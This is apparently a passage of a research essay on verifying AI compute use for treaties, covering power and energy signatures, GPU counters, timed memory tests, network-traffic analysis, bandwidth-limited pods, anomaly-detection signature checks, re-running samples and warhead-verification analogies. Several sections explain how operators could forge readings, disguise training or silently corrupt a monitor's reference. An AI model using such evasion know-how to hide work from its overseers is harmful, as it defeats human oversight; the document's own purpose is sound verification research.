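If errors were independent, waiting for two alarms in a row would reduce the false-alarm rate to 0.09%. With 1% of windows showing training, it would also raise the share of correct alarms from 25% to 91%. The verifier can also raise the threshold for an alarm, but it will then miss more training.

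### Energy per token

Rahman and Tajdari argue that energy is a signal no operator can remove. Training on a given number of tokens takes about three times as much energy as inference on the same number, because training includes a backward pass. The operator can spread this energy use over a longer period but can't avoid it without giving up the training.

In symbols, the energy spent on arithmetic is roughly

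*E* = *kNDr*

where *N* is the number of weights, *D* the number of tokens and *r* the energy per operation. The factor *k* is 2 for inference and 6 for training. The ratio of three holds if *N*, *D* and *r* are the same in both cases. A power meter measures *E*, but it doesn't count tokens, so a verifier can't tell whether the chip trained on some number of tokens or performed inference on three times as many.

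The energy per token also depends on the phase of inference. Suppose an H200 runs the model with 8 billion weights, performing 400 trillion operations a second at 700 watts in training and prefill. In single-request decode it reads the weights 266 times a second, and the estimate assumes a draw of 400 watts:

| Work | Tokens per second | Joules per token |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 8,300 | 0.084 |
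| Prefill | 25,000 | 0.028 |
| Decode for a single request | 266 | 1.5 |

One megajoule can then train on about 12 million tokens or prefill about 36 million. Decode takes about 18 times as much energy per token as training, the reverse of the expected order. Larger batches narrow the gap. If power stayed at 400 watts and attention added no memory traffic, decode would match training at a batch of about 18 requests and use less energy per token in larger batches.

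The amount of computation in training also varies. Low-rank adaptation doesn't change the original weights, so the chip can skip most of the matrix products for their gradients. It still has to pass the error back through the layers, and the total computation is about twice that of inference. Training that repeats the whole forward pass to save memory takes about four times as much computation as inference.

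Rahman and Tajdari's high accuracy isn't direct evidence for the energy argument. They added features based on cumulative energy and found power useful for recognizing training. But in the two-stage version they propose for deployment, the stage that separates training from inference depends on how the readings change over time, not on the average level of power.

The threefold ratio becomes useful if the verifier has a trustworthy token count and knows the model and how the operator serves it. The operator would then need to explain energy use three times as high as the declared inference needs. Without the token count, the argument mainly shows that hidden training uses energy, which still matters because it leaves an operator with a fixed power supply less energy for legitimate work.

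### Detailed counters and timed tests

GPUs also have performance counters that record what individual kernels do, such as how many bytes they load. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses such counters to check the size of a model during inference. In single-request decode, the number of bytes loaded per token limits how large a dense model can be. Sixteen gigabytes per token could mean 8 billion 16-bit weights or 16 billion 8-bit ones, and other counters can help distinguish them.

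The project's code, sept-usc's *Wave*, checks claims about a model's minimum or maximum size, including claims 25% above and below the true size. A customer who pays for a large model could use a check like this to find out whether the provider has substituted a smaller one. Model size is more specific than workload class, but the method assumes that the chip is doing inference, so it doesn't replace a test for training.

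Collecting the readings also slows the job down. According to Rahman and Tajdari, *Wave* uses 24 counters and identifies types of inference with 87–93% accuracy, but it adds 1,200–5,300% to the running time, so a one-minute job would take 13 to 54 minutes. This may be acceptable for a short spot check, but not for monitoring a busy data centre all day.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the verifier sends the GPU a task and measures how long the answer takes, without using any of the chip's own readings.

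Their memory test first stores a large block of random data in the GPU's memory. At unpredictable times, the verifier sends new random numbers, which the GPU must combine with the stored data in a long calculation that reads the data in an irregular order. The verifier checks both the answer and the delay. On an H100 with 60 GB of stored data, the answer took at least 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the host computer's memory instead of the GPU's. A language model with 72 billion weights, too large for the GPU, pushed part of the data out and caused a visible delay.

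On an H100 with 80 GB of memory, the test leaves 20 GB for other work. At 16 bytes per weight, that is enough to fully train a model with 1.25 billion weights on a single GPU, before counting intermediate results. The test therefore limits training without identifying it. It also limits legitimate inference, because the operator has to give up three-quarters of the memory.

Monfared and colleagues also tested puzzles that take longer to solve when the GPU is busy with other work. One consists of matrix multiplications, so it competes with AI work for the same arithmetic units, and larger language models delayed it more. The experiment shows that solving times depend on how busy the GPU is, but it doesn't show that they can reveal training, because the competing models were doing inference. The continuous puzzles used extra power, and some noticeably slowed the language models. Monfared and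 colleagues report no detection or false-alarm rates, so nobody can yet compare their tests with the nine-reading classifier.

### Who controls the readings

The nine readings reach the verifier through software on the host computer. Monfared and colleagues point out that anyone with full control of that computer can reset, forge or suppress the GPU's counters. The operator could therefore choose which numbers even a perfect classifier receives.

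This is a smaller problem when a cloud company monitors its customers, because the company controls the host and the customer controls only the programs that run on it. Rahman and Tajdari's results apply most directly to that case. If a regulator or foreign government wants to monitor an operator that owns its machines, the results hold only if special hardware protects the readings.

Rahman and Tajdari list the protections such a system would need. The monitoring program has to get its readings by a route the operator can't alter. The hardware has to sign them with an internal key, using a fresh random number each time so that nobody can resend old readings. It also has to confirm at start-up that the monitoring program is the approved one. A follow-up project, Manifund's *adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, describes weaknesses in Nvidia's software and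 in the operating system that could let an operator submit false readings.

The monitoring program could run in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor meant to keep out even the machine's owner. Monfared and colleagues doubt that this is enough. Researchers have repeatedly broken such environments on ordinary processors, and Nvidia excludes advanced physical attacks from the threats its own version is meant to withstand. An operator with the machine in its own building is well placed to attempt such attacks. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, also considers it unclear whether the security assumptions are acceptable.

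Scher and Thiergart describe a sturdier alternative, a separate secure processor next to the AI chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. They estimated in 2024 that this would take two to five years and thought that one version could fit existing chips. Petrie, in *Guaranteeable Memory*, proposes a small chip beneath the stacks of memory in an AI processor. It would observe the memory traffic directly and could certify snapshots of the memory's contents. Two snapshots taken at different times could show whether the weights had changed, if the verifier knew where in memory to look. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) still lists memory-monitoring chips and tamper-proof enclosures as proposed solutions, so a verifier can't count on having either soon.

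Power is the easiest of the nine readings to check from outside. Rahman and Tajdari compared a desktop GPU's power readings with those from a plug-in meter. During ordinary work, each additional watt the GPU reported corresponded to about 0.97 watts at the wall, with a typical error of 38 watts for the whole computer. A verifier could therefore use a meter to detect a large false power reading, but might have no outside check on a false reading for memory use without also running a timed test like Monfared and colleagues'.

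## Network traffic and the layout of connections

All nine readings in Rahman and Tajdari's study describe one GPU at a time. Two of them are the rates at which data enters and leaves the chip, but neither shows where the data comes from or goes. A record of network traffic shows both, because each entry lists a sender, a receiver, a size and a time. A power meter on 1,000 GPUs gives only their total, while a traffic record can distinguish 499,500 pairs of GPUs. The way a program divides its work among chips determines which ones need each other's results and how often, so communication reveals more about the program's structure than power does.

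### What each kind of work sends

A large training run usually keeps several copies of the model, called replicas, and gives each one different data. An operation called an all-reduce combines their gradients before each optimizer update.

Avesani, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *The Life of a Token*, a tutorial on training traffic, explain a common way to do this. The *p* replicas form a ring and cut the gradients into *p* pieces. The pieces travel around the ring once to be added up and once more to deliver the totals. Each trip takes *p* − 1 steps, and in each step every replica sends one piece. If the gradients take up *M* bytes, a replica sends

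2 × *M* × (*p* − 1)/*p*

bytes per update. For a model with 70 billion weights and 16-bit gradients, *M* is 140 GB. Each replica then sends 245 GB if there are eight replicas and 276 GB if there are 64, and the amount approaches 280 GB as the number grows. It also receives as much as it sends.

A language model's answers are tiny by comparison. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits, or just over two bytes, are enough to identify one. A server that generates 1,000 tokens a second would need about four years to send out 280 GB of them. For the version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights, Scher and Thiergart estimated that a group of 128 H100s has to send 131 GB of gradients per second in training, and receive as much, but needs only about 85 KB of tokens per second for inference, a ratio of about 1.5 million to one.

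This gap exists only at the outer edge of an inference system. If a model is too large for one GPU, the GPUs that share it have to exchange intermediate results. According to *Towards Training Private LLMs* (2026), inference systems commonly split each layer among several GPUs, which then combine their partial results at every layer. The messages are small but frequent, and the next token has to wait for them. In the large Llama model, the intermediate result for one token between two layers is 16,384 16-bit numbers, or 33 KB, about 15,000 times the size of the token itself.

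Training also sends intermediate results between GPUs, but in both directions. Avesani and colleagues give the example of a small model with 128 million weights whose layers are divided among eight GPUs. Each GPU passes 50 MB to the next one in the forward pass, and the same amount comes back in the backward pass. Inference has no backward pass, so the intermediate results only go forward.

Simulations have other traffic patterns. Suppose each chip holds a cube of 512 × 512 × 512 grid cells. A stencil code needs the values just across the cube's six faces, so each chip exchanges about 12.6 MB per variable in double precision with the same few neighbours in every time step. This is a little over 1% of the data it stores. A spectral code represents a field as a sum of waves, using Fourier transforms that need values from the whole width of the grid. The chips therefore redistribute nearly all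 their data, about 1.1 GB per variable on each chip, and every chip sends a piece to many or all of the others. Many solvers also add up a few numbers over the whole grid, using an all-reduce like the one in training but with a few bytes instead of many gigabytes.

A verifier could look for these patterns in the installed cables and switches, which determine what the machines could do, or in the volume and timing of traffic, which depend on what the machines are doing. Reading the messages would reveal far more, including information the operator has good reason to keep secret.

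### Cables as evidence

An inspector can learn a lot from cables without measuring traffic. If each of a server's eight GPUs has a connection of 400 gigabits per second, the server can send 280 GB of gradients in about 0.7 seconds. The same transfer would take 37 minutes over a single cable of one gigabit per second, a normal speed for an office network. At that speed, a training run with 100,000 updates would spend seven years just exchanging gradients.

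Slow connections are strong evidence against a large training run, but fast ones are only weak evidence for one, because large simulations and some inference systems need them too. *ARK* (Lin, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), for example, mentions a set-up that serves the language model DeepSeek-V3 on 96 H100s.

Scher and Thiergart propose using the layout to restrict communication between chips. Chips would sit in pods of 128, with fast connections inside each pod but a limit of one megabit per second in each direction between the pod and everything else. That is 125 KB per second, which is enough for the tokens of a busy inference service, but a single transfer of 140 GB of gradients would take 13 days. To allow for training methods that communicate less, they assumed a run that needs only a ten-thousandth of the usual bandwidth. The limit would still slow that run by a factor of about 100.

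They also considered a run that divides the model's layers among pods instead of giving each pod a full replica. If the intermediate result for each token were 10 KB, the limit would allow 12.5 tokens per second, compared with the roughly 2.6 million per second that Llama's training processed.

The restriction has practical drawbacks. Loading the large Llama model through such a connection would take about 75 days, so the pod would need a switch that periodically allows full speed, perhaps every 48 hours. Models that produce images or video might not be able to send out their results. Inspectors would have to make sure that the slow cable was the pod's only connection, which could mean shielding the pod against radio signals.

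In 2024, Scher and Thiergart rated the feasibility of limits in the networking equipment "High" and estimated that developing them would take one to two years. Inspections and security cameras could confirm that nobody had changed the cables. A limit built into the chips would be harder to undo but would require new hardware. They rated that version "Medium" and estimated three to five years. They stress that one megabit is an illustration, and that regulators would need to adjust the real limit as training methods change.

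The limit's effect depends on the threshold it is meant to enforce. At 400 trillion useful operations per second for each GPU, an isolated pod of 128 would need 62 years to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the California and New York laws. It would take about seven and a half months to reach 10²⁴, above which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would ban training, and a little over two days to reach 10²², where their approval requirement begins. Limiting pods to this size would prevent the largest runs but could not by itself enforce the stricter treaty.

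### Training jobs in traffic records

The most relevant test so far comes from a company platform that hosts customers' training jobs. The platform's engineers can't see how customers have set up their jobs, which makes it hard to find out why one is slow. In *LLMPrism*, Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2025) tried to work this out from records that the network switches already provide. The records contain the time, sender, receiver, size and duration of each transfer, but not its contents.

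The researchers started with one minute of records from 2,880 GPUs. Their program put any two GPUs that exchanged data into the same group. It then merged groups that occupied exactly the same servers, because traffic inside a server never reaches the switches. This identified 19 training jobs, which they confirmed with the people running them.

The program next worked out how each job divided its model. GPUs that hold neighbouring layers send each other messages of one constant size, while a gradient exchange is so large that it usually breaks up into transfers of several sizes. In five jobs with 1,024 GPUs each, the program classified every connection correctly from one minute of records. It applied the rule that if GPU A exchanges gradients with GPU B, and B with C, then A and C belong to the same group. Without this rule, accuracy was 96%. The program also reconstructed the timing of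 the training steps to within 0.3%.

Network traffic provides much more information than a facility's power meter. The cadence tracker of Kimpson and colleagues can flag a regular rhythm, but it doesn't show how many chips share it. A verifier who knows how many GPUs a job uses and how long it runs can calculate the most operations it could have performed. The volume of the gradient exchange also indicates the model's rough size, since 280 GB per update would correspond to about 70 billion weights with 16-bit gradients. A chip's power-management circuit can cause false alarms in a power trace, but it wouldn't produce this traffic because it doesn't send gradients to other chips.

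However, Jiang and colleagues tested the program on a training platform, with internal customers who had no reason to hide anything. Their results show that traffic reveals the structure of a training job, but they don't measure how well it distinguishes training from inference. The grouping step would presumably also find the GPUs running a simulation or a large inference service.

Other studies suggest why training is easy to follow. *Supercharging Packet-level Network Simulation of Large Model Training via Memoization and Fast-Forwarding* (2026) examined a real run on 256 A100s and counted 65,870 cases in which transfers competed for the same connections. These fell into only 1,488 distinct patterns, each occurring about 44 times on average. *Beyond Traffic Matrix* (2026) contrasts this regularity with ordinary cloud traffic, which is predictable overall but random in detail. Traffic from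 an inference service with many independent users should be closer to the cloud pattern, although traffic from a batch inference job may not be.

### Taps and the contents of messages

Jiang and colleagues could trust their records because the platform's owner controls the switches. A verifier who doesn't trust the operator would want a network tap, a separate device that copies the data passing through a cable. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes taps among six largely independent ways of checking what AI data centres do.

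A tap closer to the chip can record more but is harder to build. A tap between servers would have to handle about 100 GB per second, on equipment that is fairly modular and has open specifications. A tap between chips in the same server would have to handle terabytes per second, on connections that are proprietary or packaged with the chip. Baker and colleagues expect that manufacturers would have to redesign this hardware to accommodate taps.

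Taps between servers would miss most of the bytes sent during training, but they could still record the traffic most characteristic of it, the exchange of gradients between replicas. *UB-Mesh* (2025), which proposes a new network design for data centres, attributes about 97% of training traffic to splitting individual layers and long texts among chips. Engineers usually keep the splitting of layers inside a server or another closely connected group. The exchange of gradients is part of the remaining 3% or so, and it often crosses between servers.

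For this purpose, the tap needs to record only sizes, times and addresses. Baker and colleagues envision more ambitious taps that would record random samples of everything the chips exchange, including the programs they run. A verifier would then check whether the cluster ran only the code that the operator had declared. Sampling is necessary because traffic at 100 GB per second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. They call the analysis an unsolved problem.

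Such a tap could reveal the operator's model and its customers' prompts. To protect them, Baker and colleagues suggest analysing the samples on computers that both sides have secured. They also suggest letting both sides inspect the design of the taps, which could otherwise be used for espionage or sabotage. If the messages are encrypted, the verifier can read them only if the operator shares the keys. But encryption usually leaves the size and timing of a transfer visible, so it wouldn't necessarily stop a method like LLMPrism.

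Baker and colleagues expect that operators could get around these devices until researchers make substantial progress, but they don't estimate when that will happen. They note that precise monitoring might take one device per chip, or millions in total.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes postponing the confidentiality problem by putting taps on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. Each tap computes a hash of the traffic, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. An auditor could later demand the data behind a particular hash and have it checked in a facility designed to keep it private. This would make it harder to take the results of undeclared work out of the building secretly, but it would not show what the chips inside were doing. The developers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing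 a small team of engineers for a few months. They have published a design but no test results.

### Inference that moves a lot of data

Changes in inference systems have made their traffic look more like training traffic. Many companies now run prefill and decode on separate groups of GPUs because the two phases put such different demands on a chip. The prefill group must send the decode group the KV cache, which holds the intermediate results that attention will need. For the large Llama model, Lin and colleagues calculate a cache of about half a megabyte per token, roughly 250,000 times the size of the token itself. A prompt of 100,000 tokens produces a 48 GB cache, as large as the 16-bit gradients of a model with 24 billion weights.

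At 400 gigabits per second, sending 48 GB takes nearly a second, about as long as a typical training cycle. *Lynx* (2026) reports about two seconds for a 23.5 GB cache on a slower network, at 100 gigabits per second. According to *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026), DeepSeek's system and Mooncake, the system behind the Kimi chatbot, resend the full cache at every turn of a conversation.

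A large burst of traffic is therefore no longer a sign of training by itself. Direction and regularity are better signs. A KV cache moves one way, from prefill to decode. Its size depends on prompt length, and in Mooncake and DeepSeek's system the receiver depends on which decode servers are least busy. Training replicas send and receive the same amount of data with the same partners at every update.

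This change also creates a problem for bandwidth limits. If prefill and decode were in different pods, transferring a 48 GB cache between them at one megabit per second would take more than four days, so an operator would have to keep both in the same pod. The 96-GPU DeepSeek-V3 set-up would fit in a pod of 128 GPUs, but a larger set-up might not.

Mixture-of-experts models make it even harder to identify a workload from its network traffic. *InfiniLoRA* (2026) describes how inference systems place the experts on different GPUs and send each token to the GPUs that hold its experts. Every GPU may then exchange data with every other one, as in a spectral simulation. The sizes of the transfers might distinguish the two, since a spectral code usually sends pieces of equal size, while the number of tokens sent to each expert depends on the text.

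Network traffic might distinguish GPUs that generate answers for reinforcement learning from GPUs that serve customers, which power traces can't do. The generating GPUs need new weights after each update. A model with 70 billion weights in 16-bit format requires a 140 GB transfer for each copy, perhaps every few minutes. Loading a model for customers causes the same kind of transfer, but much less often. Repeated transfers from GPUs that exchange gradients to GPUs that don't would be good evidence that both groups belong to the same training run.

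A limit of one megabit per second would block these deliveries between pods, except when the connection was open for loading models, but it would not slow the generation itself. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that their limits could become much less effective if producing training data came to dominate the cost of training.

### Which kinds of work the network separates

The table shows what I think a verifier could learn from the size, timing and direction of traffic between servers, without reading any messages. I assume that the operator is not trying to hide anything.

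| Kinds of work | Separable? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training with many replicas and inference within single servers | Yes | Only training exchanges gradients between servers |
| Training with many replicas and inference with separate prefill and decode | Probably | Gradients go both ways, at regular intervals |
| Generating answers for reinforcement learning and serving customers | Probably | Only the first needs new weights every few minutes |
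| Training with many replicas and a stencil simulation | Probably | The simulation sends less data, to fewer partners |
| Inference with a mixture-of-experts model and a spectral simulation | Uncertain | Both can send data from every chip to every other |
| Training and inference within single servers | No | Neither has to send much to other servers |
| Two training runs on different data | No | The transfers have the same sizes and times |

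Only the first answer seems reliable to me without further tests. The others depend on how developers write their software, and the test on 2,880 GPUs covered only training workloads. A useful next experiment would apply the same method to a data centre that also runs large inference services and simulations.

Work within a single server is a limited gap, because eight H100s, at the same rate as before, would perform about 3 × 10²² operations in 100 days. That is above the level at which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would require approval, but far below the level they would ban.

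The size and timing of network messages reveal little about what a model is learning. This limit is fundamental, because a gradient takes up two bytes in 16-bit format whatever its value. Training a model on recipes therefore produces messages of the same size and at the same times as training it on instructions for growing a pathogen. A run that discards its updates can produce the same traffic. Mixture-of-experts models are a partial exception, as they are for power, because the text affects how many tokens go to each GPU.

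## Declared work checked against the trace

Traffic records, like power traces, often fit more than one kind of work. A verifier can avoid much of this problem by first asking the operator what the chips are doing. Checking whether the records fit the operator's answer is usually easier than identifying the work from the records alone.

If an operator declares what a chip is running, the verifier doesn't have to infer this from the power trace and only has to check that the trace is consistent with the declaration. For a chip declared to serve a certain language model, the verifier needs only a recording of the same chip serving that model for comparison. Scher and Thiergart described such a signature check in 2024. An inspector would measure the chips' power while reviewing the code to confirm that the work was permitted, and would later compare only the power with this baseline.

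A classifier needs examples of training runs, preferably including every disguise an operator might use, and it often has to work on chips other than the ones it learned from. A signature check doesn't need those examples or have to work across different chips. It should also be harder to fool, because hidden work has to closely resemble the declared work instead of just looking unlike training. However, it requires the operator to declare everything the chips do and the verifier to obtain recordings that nobody has tampered with.

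### A detector that never learned from training

In November 2026, Kimpson tested a signature check on the supply current of one H200. The recordings totaled 23.4 hours across 62 runs, and all the AI work used one language model with 168 million weights. The declared work was decode, prefill and idling. The other runs included ordinary training, training disguised in five ways, and non-AI programs.

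Kimpson's detector is an isolation forest, a method for finding unusual data without examples of what to look for. It describes each five-second window of current by 25 features. Each of its 500 trees picks a feature at random, splits the windows at a random value of that feature, and repeats this until the windows are separated from each other. A window unlike the rest usually ends up alone after only a few splits. Its score is

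2^(−*d*/*c*)

where *d* is the average number of splits needed to isolate it and *c* is the number expected for a typical window, about 10 with the software's default settings. A typical window therefore scores 0.5. One that takes only five splits scores about 0.71, and one that takes 14 scores about 0.39.

Kimpson fitted the forest to 680 windows of declared work, a little under an hour of recordings. The alarm threshold was 0.629, the score that 5% of windows exceeded in a separate half-hour of decode and idle recordings. The two sets of recordings together form the reference.

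The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the training windows under every disguise, although it had no examples of training, disguised or not. On a separate test day, it wrongly flagged 0.6% of decode windows and 0.1% of idle windows.

Kimpson also ran the detector as a continuous monitor, which checked a new window every second and raised an alarm when three of the last five windows were suspicious. The test day contained 188 complete episodes of training hidden within declared inference, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The monitor detected all of them. In 47 cases an alarm was already on when the episode began. In the other 141, the median delay before an alarm was 3.0 seconds. The monitor also detected all 188 episodes with other reasonable thresholds and alarm rules.

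The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all but 28 minutes of that time. It raised no alarms during those 28 minutes of decode, but that period is too short to show that false alarms are rare. The true rate during decode could be as high as six an hour. The test day included no prefill. Even one alarm per 8.8 hours would add up to about 1,100 an hour at a site with 10,000 chips, so a verifier would need to combine evidence across chips before sending inspectors.

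The margin between permitted and hidden work was also thin. Declared windows scored between 0.39 and 0.68, while training and non-AI windows scored between 0.66 and 0.71. The ranges overlapped only at the first window of each decode run. But the threshold is uncertain, because it depends on one short recording each of decode and idle. Kimpson's estimated range for the threshold extends to 0.641, and the lowest score in the best-hidden run was 0.658. A modest change in the declared work or the equipment could close that gap.

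Kimpson also trained a classifier on recordings from the same GPU, including labelled examples of training, and it did nearly as well. It detected all 188 episodes but raised three false alarms during the 28 minutes of decode, while the signature check raised none. A difference of three alarms in so short a time is weak evidence that the signature check is better. It seems to matter more that both detectors had recordings of the declared work from the monitored chip, which the classifiers trained on other collections lacked.

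### Loud and silent failures

The reference is the weak point of a signature check, because the verifier has to make the reference recordings on hardware the operator controls. Kimpson distinguishes two ways a bad reference can make the check fail. A loud failure produces alarms on declared work, so the verifier notices the problem. In a silent failure, the monitor misses hidden training and raises no alarm on declared work.

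Leaving out a declared workload usually causes an obvious failure. When Kimpson left prefill out of the forest's recordings, the detector flagged every prefill window. When the reference contained only decode, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the chip's idle time. Such a monitor is useless, but the verifier would soon notice the problem and could record the missing work.

The silent failure occurred because Kimpson fitted the forest to decode alone but set the threshold using both decode and idle. The forest had no examples of an idle chip, so it gave idle windows high scores, which raised the threshold from 0.629 to 0.786, above the scores of hidden training. The monitor missed all 188 episodes and stayed quiet during declared decode, as a working monitor would. Inspectors could cause this failure by an honest mistake. An operator could also cause it deliberately by corrupting the recordings,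 and Kimpson found that this takes only a small amount of training in the wrong place.

Inspectors therefore have to witness the recordings and make sure the operator can't train during them. Kimpson didn't have to solve this problem, because the recordings came from Kimpson's own honest runs. Inspectors could review the code during the recording, as Scher and Thiergart suggest, but they would also need to know that the chip was running that code.

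The recordings should also cover several sessions. In a rough test, Kimpson built references from about four minutes of decode on a single day. These references flagged 29% of decode windows from other days, compared with 11% of those from the rest of the same run. The full reference, which spanned several days, flagged only 5 of 850 decode windows. Idle recordings were less stable. The full reference flagged 0.1% of idle windows one day and 9% the next, possibly because of the interference in recordings of an idle chip.

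After that, the verifier needs to keep testing the monitor, since silence is no evidence that it works. The simplest test is to run some training openly and see whether the monitor flags it. Kimpson's working monitor flagged all of the ordinary training, while the silent one flagged 0.17%. But ordinary training is very different from declared inference, so a weakened monitor can pass this test and still miss better-hidden work. The test cases have to resemble the declared work about as closely as the hidden work would, so the verifier needs examples of hidden training even though the monitor can operate without them.

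### What an alarm means

An alarm from a signature check indicates undeclared work, which may or may not be training. Kimpson's non-AI programs scored in the same range as hidden training, from 0.66 to 0.71, and the monitor was in alarm for 99.8% of the time they ran. The classifier, which detects training specifically, raised no alarm on them. A higher score doesn't make training more likely, because the score measures only how unusual a window is compared with the reference. Even when training did cause the alarm, the operator may have discarded the updates.

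Kimpson compares an alarm with an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation but doesn't establish a violation. The operator may have made a mistake or had to depart from the declared work for a good reason. Even a new version of the serving software might change the trace.

How serious an alarm is depends on the agreement. If the agreement requires operators to declare every workload, undeclared work is a breach whatever it is. This makes the verifier's task manageable, because only traces of declared work are permitted. Under a treaty that bans only large training runs, most alarms might come from harmless work that someone forgot to declare. A verifier could then use a classifier to decide which alarms to investigate first, but disguised training is the work a classifier is most likely to miss.

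### Running samples again

A signature check compares declared work with a trace, but it doesn't show that the chips produced the results the operator reported. To check that, a verifier can rerun parts of the work. Shavit proposed an early version of this in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a copy of the weights held in their memory, and the developer would keep a record of the training, so that inspectors could check whether the recorded training had produced the saved weights.

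Suppose that a developer saves the weights 10,000 times during a run. The verifier picks some of the intervals at random, starts from the saved weights, repeats the training with the recorded data, and compares the result with the next saved copy. If a share *q* of the intervals is false, the chance that *n* random checks find at least one false interval is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

If 10% of the declarations are false, the verifier needs 29 random checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one, which takes about 0.3% of the original computing. If only 1% are false, the same chance requires 299 checks, or about 3% of the original computing.

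Baker and colleagues describe how to extend the method to other kinds of work. For inference, the verifier reruns a random sample of the recorded prompts. For a simulation, the verifier starts from one saved state, such as the positions and speeds of all the particles, and calculates the next. If no such method exists for a program, the operator could move it from AI chips to ordinary processors, or show the work openly to the verifier if it isn't sensitive.

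Honest results don't always match exactly, because computers round after each addition and the order of the additions therefore matters. With three significant digits, adding 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 from left to right gives 1.00, because each small number disappears in the rounding. Adding the two small numbers first gives 1.01. GPUs can add numbers in a different order from one run to the next, and different chip models can split up the same multiplication differently. Baker and colleagues think that operators could eliminate this variation in inference with little overhead. In some training experiments, the variation was small compared with the discrepancies that cheating caused.

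A dishonest operator might also construct a record that passes the re-run even though the training didn't happen as described. Baker and colleagues list further tests that would make this harder. For example, a verifier can require that the starting weights and the order of the data be random, or check whether each saved model remembers its most recent training data better than older data, as a genuine one should. Testing of these defences has been limited. Random data order also doesn't suit reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its training data during training.

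The main obstacle to repeating the work is that the verifier needs the operator's code, weights and data, which Scher and Thiergart expect to be among a government's most closely guarded secrets in some futures. The re-runs would have to take place in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak anything, which would be difficult to build. A signature check needs such access only while inspectors make the recordings.

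Re-running and power measurements complement each other. A re-run confirms that declared work is genuine but can't detect work that the operator left out of the declaration. A meter can help with that, because the declared work should account for nearly all of the chips' time and energy. (If the verifier knows the clock speed, re-running also lowers β, the energy bound on undeclared work, as Kimpson and colleagues calculated.)

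Suppose a site has 1,000 H100s and declares a single training run of 10²⁴ operations over 30 days. The site had 720,000 chip-hours available in that time. In one method that Baker and colleagues describe, the verifier confirms the number of operations and divides it by the number an efficient operator could perform per chip-hour. At 50% utilization, the run should have taken about 562,000 chip-hours. That leaves 158,000 unexplained, enough for another 2.8 × 10²³ operations at the same utilization. But an honest operator who reached only 40% would have spent 702,000 chip-hours on the declared run and could not prove it from the operation count alone.

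Baker and colleagues instead propose counting the chip-hours in which the trace matches the expected signature of the declared run. If 702,000 of 720,000 chip-hours match, only 18,000 remain unexplained, enough for about 3 × 10²² operations. They would record the expected signature on the verifier's own hardware, which keeps the operator from tampering with the recording but works only if similar chips produce similar traces. They leave open whether an operator could imitate the signature while spending less time on the declared work than the trace suggests.

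### Templates and attributes in warhead verification

Arms-control researchers have worked on a similar problem since the 1980s. Treaties between the United States and Russia have limited missiles, submarines and bombers, which inspectors can count without looking inside a warhead. Under a treaty that limited warheads themselves, inspectors would have to confirm that an object is a real warhead without learning how it is built. *Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Yan and Glaser, 2015) reviews the two main approaches, which use templates and attributes.

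A template is a recording of the radiation from a reference warhead, which inspectors compare with the radiation from each later item. An attribute is a property that any genuine warhead should have. One Russian-built system tests for three attributes: plutonium is present, its mass is above 2 kg, and its ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1. According to the conference version of the review, *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*, specialists generally consider templates harder to cheat and best suited to large numbers of identical items. Attributes suit mixed items that share features, and need no stored reference.

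Kimpson's signature check is a template method. The classifiers of Gargiulo and Kulp and of Rahman and Tajdari are closer to attribute tests, since they check for properties that training runs share, such as a dip during the optimizer update. A signature check would probably work best at a site that runs a few services on thousands of identical chips, and worst at a research laboratory that tries new programs every day.

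A template doesn't have to be detailed to be useful. Glaser, Barak and colleagues (2020) point out in *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* that one successful system compares only 16 numbers per item, fewer than Kimpson's 25 features. Yan and Glaser describe a blind test in which another system correctly distinguished 16 types of weapons and components.

The hardest problem with templates is proving that the reference item, sometimes called the "golden warhead", is real. One proposed solution is for inspectors to select it at random from warheads on deployed missiles, because a state is unlikely to put fakes on missiles it relies on for its defence. Verifiers of AI chips don't have an equally good solution. They could choose at random which chips to record and when, but an operator might be training in secret on any of them. A chip can also switch programs within a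 second, whereas a warhead remains the same object from one inspection to the next.

A match between the trace and the declared work also may not prove that the declared work was done. Fichtlscherer and Kütt (2024), in *Uniqueness, Reproducibility and Discrimination of Nuclear Warhead Gamma Signatures*, treat it as an open question whether a warhead's radiation signature is unique or whether a hoax object could imitate it. The thin margin in Kimpson's scores raises the same question for power traces, and researchers have had far less time to study it there.

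Warhead inspections use information barriers, devices that process the secret measurement internally and display only "yes" or "no". A signature check could work the same way. If both sides trusted the device, the operator would have less reason to fear that the probe could reveal prompts or model architectures.

### What a matching trace leaves open

A match means the chip's current resembled the recordings of declared work, but other work could have produced the same trace. Two models with the same architecture but different weights load the hardware almost the same way, so an operator might replace an approved chatbot with an unapproved one without changing the trace. Kimpson recorded only one model, so it is unknown how different a second model would have to be for the check to detect it. Re-running a sample of prompts would probably reveal the substitution, because the two models would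 give different answers.

Neither method can verify the purpose of the work. A laboratory could truthfully declare that it serves a certain model, match the reference perfectly, and use the answers to train another model somewhere else. Re-running its prompts would confirm that the declared model produced those answers, but wouldn't show what happened to them afterwards. The meaning comes from the operator's declaration, so if the declared purpose is false, no one could use the trace to correct it, even with a larger experiment.

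Larger experiments could settle several questions that Kimpson's left open, because it used one small model on one GPU, with a probe that covered only that GPU. A model spread over thousands of chips would add pauses for communication, and a meter shared by several chips would mix their traces. Kimpson and colleagues designed their cadence tracker for a facility's meter, but it looks for a regular cycle instead of comparing the trace with recordings of a particular site.

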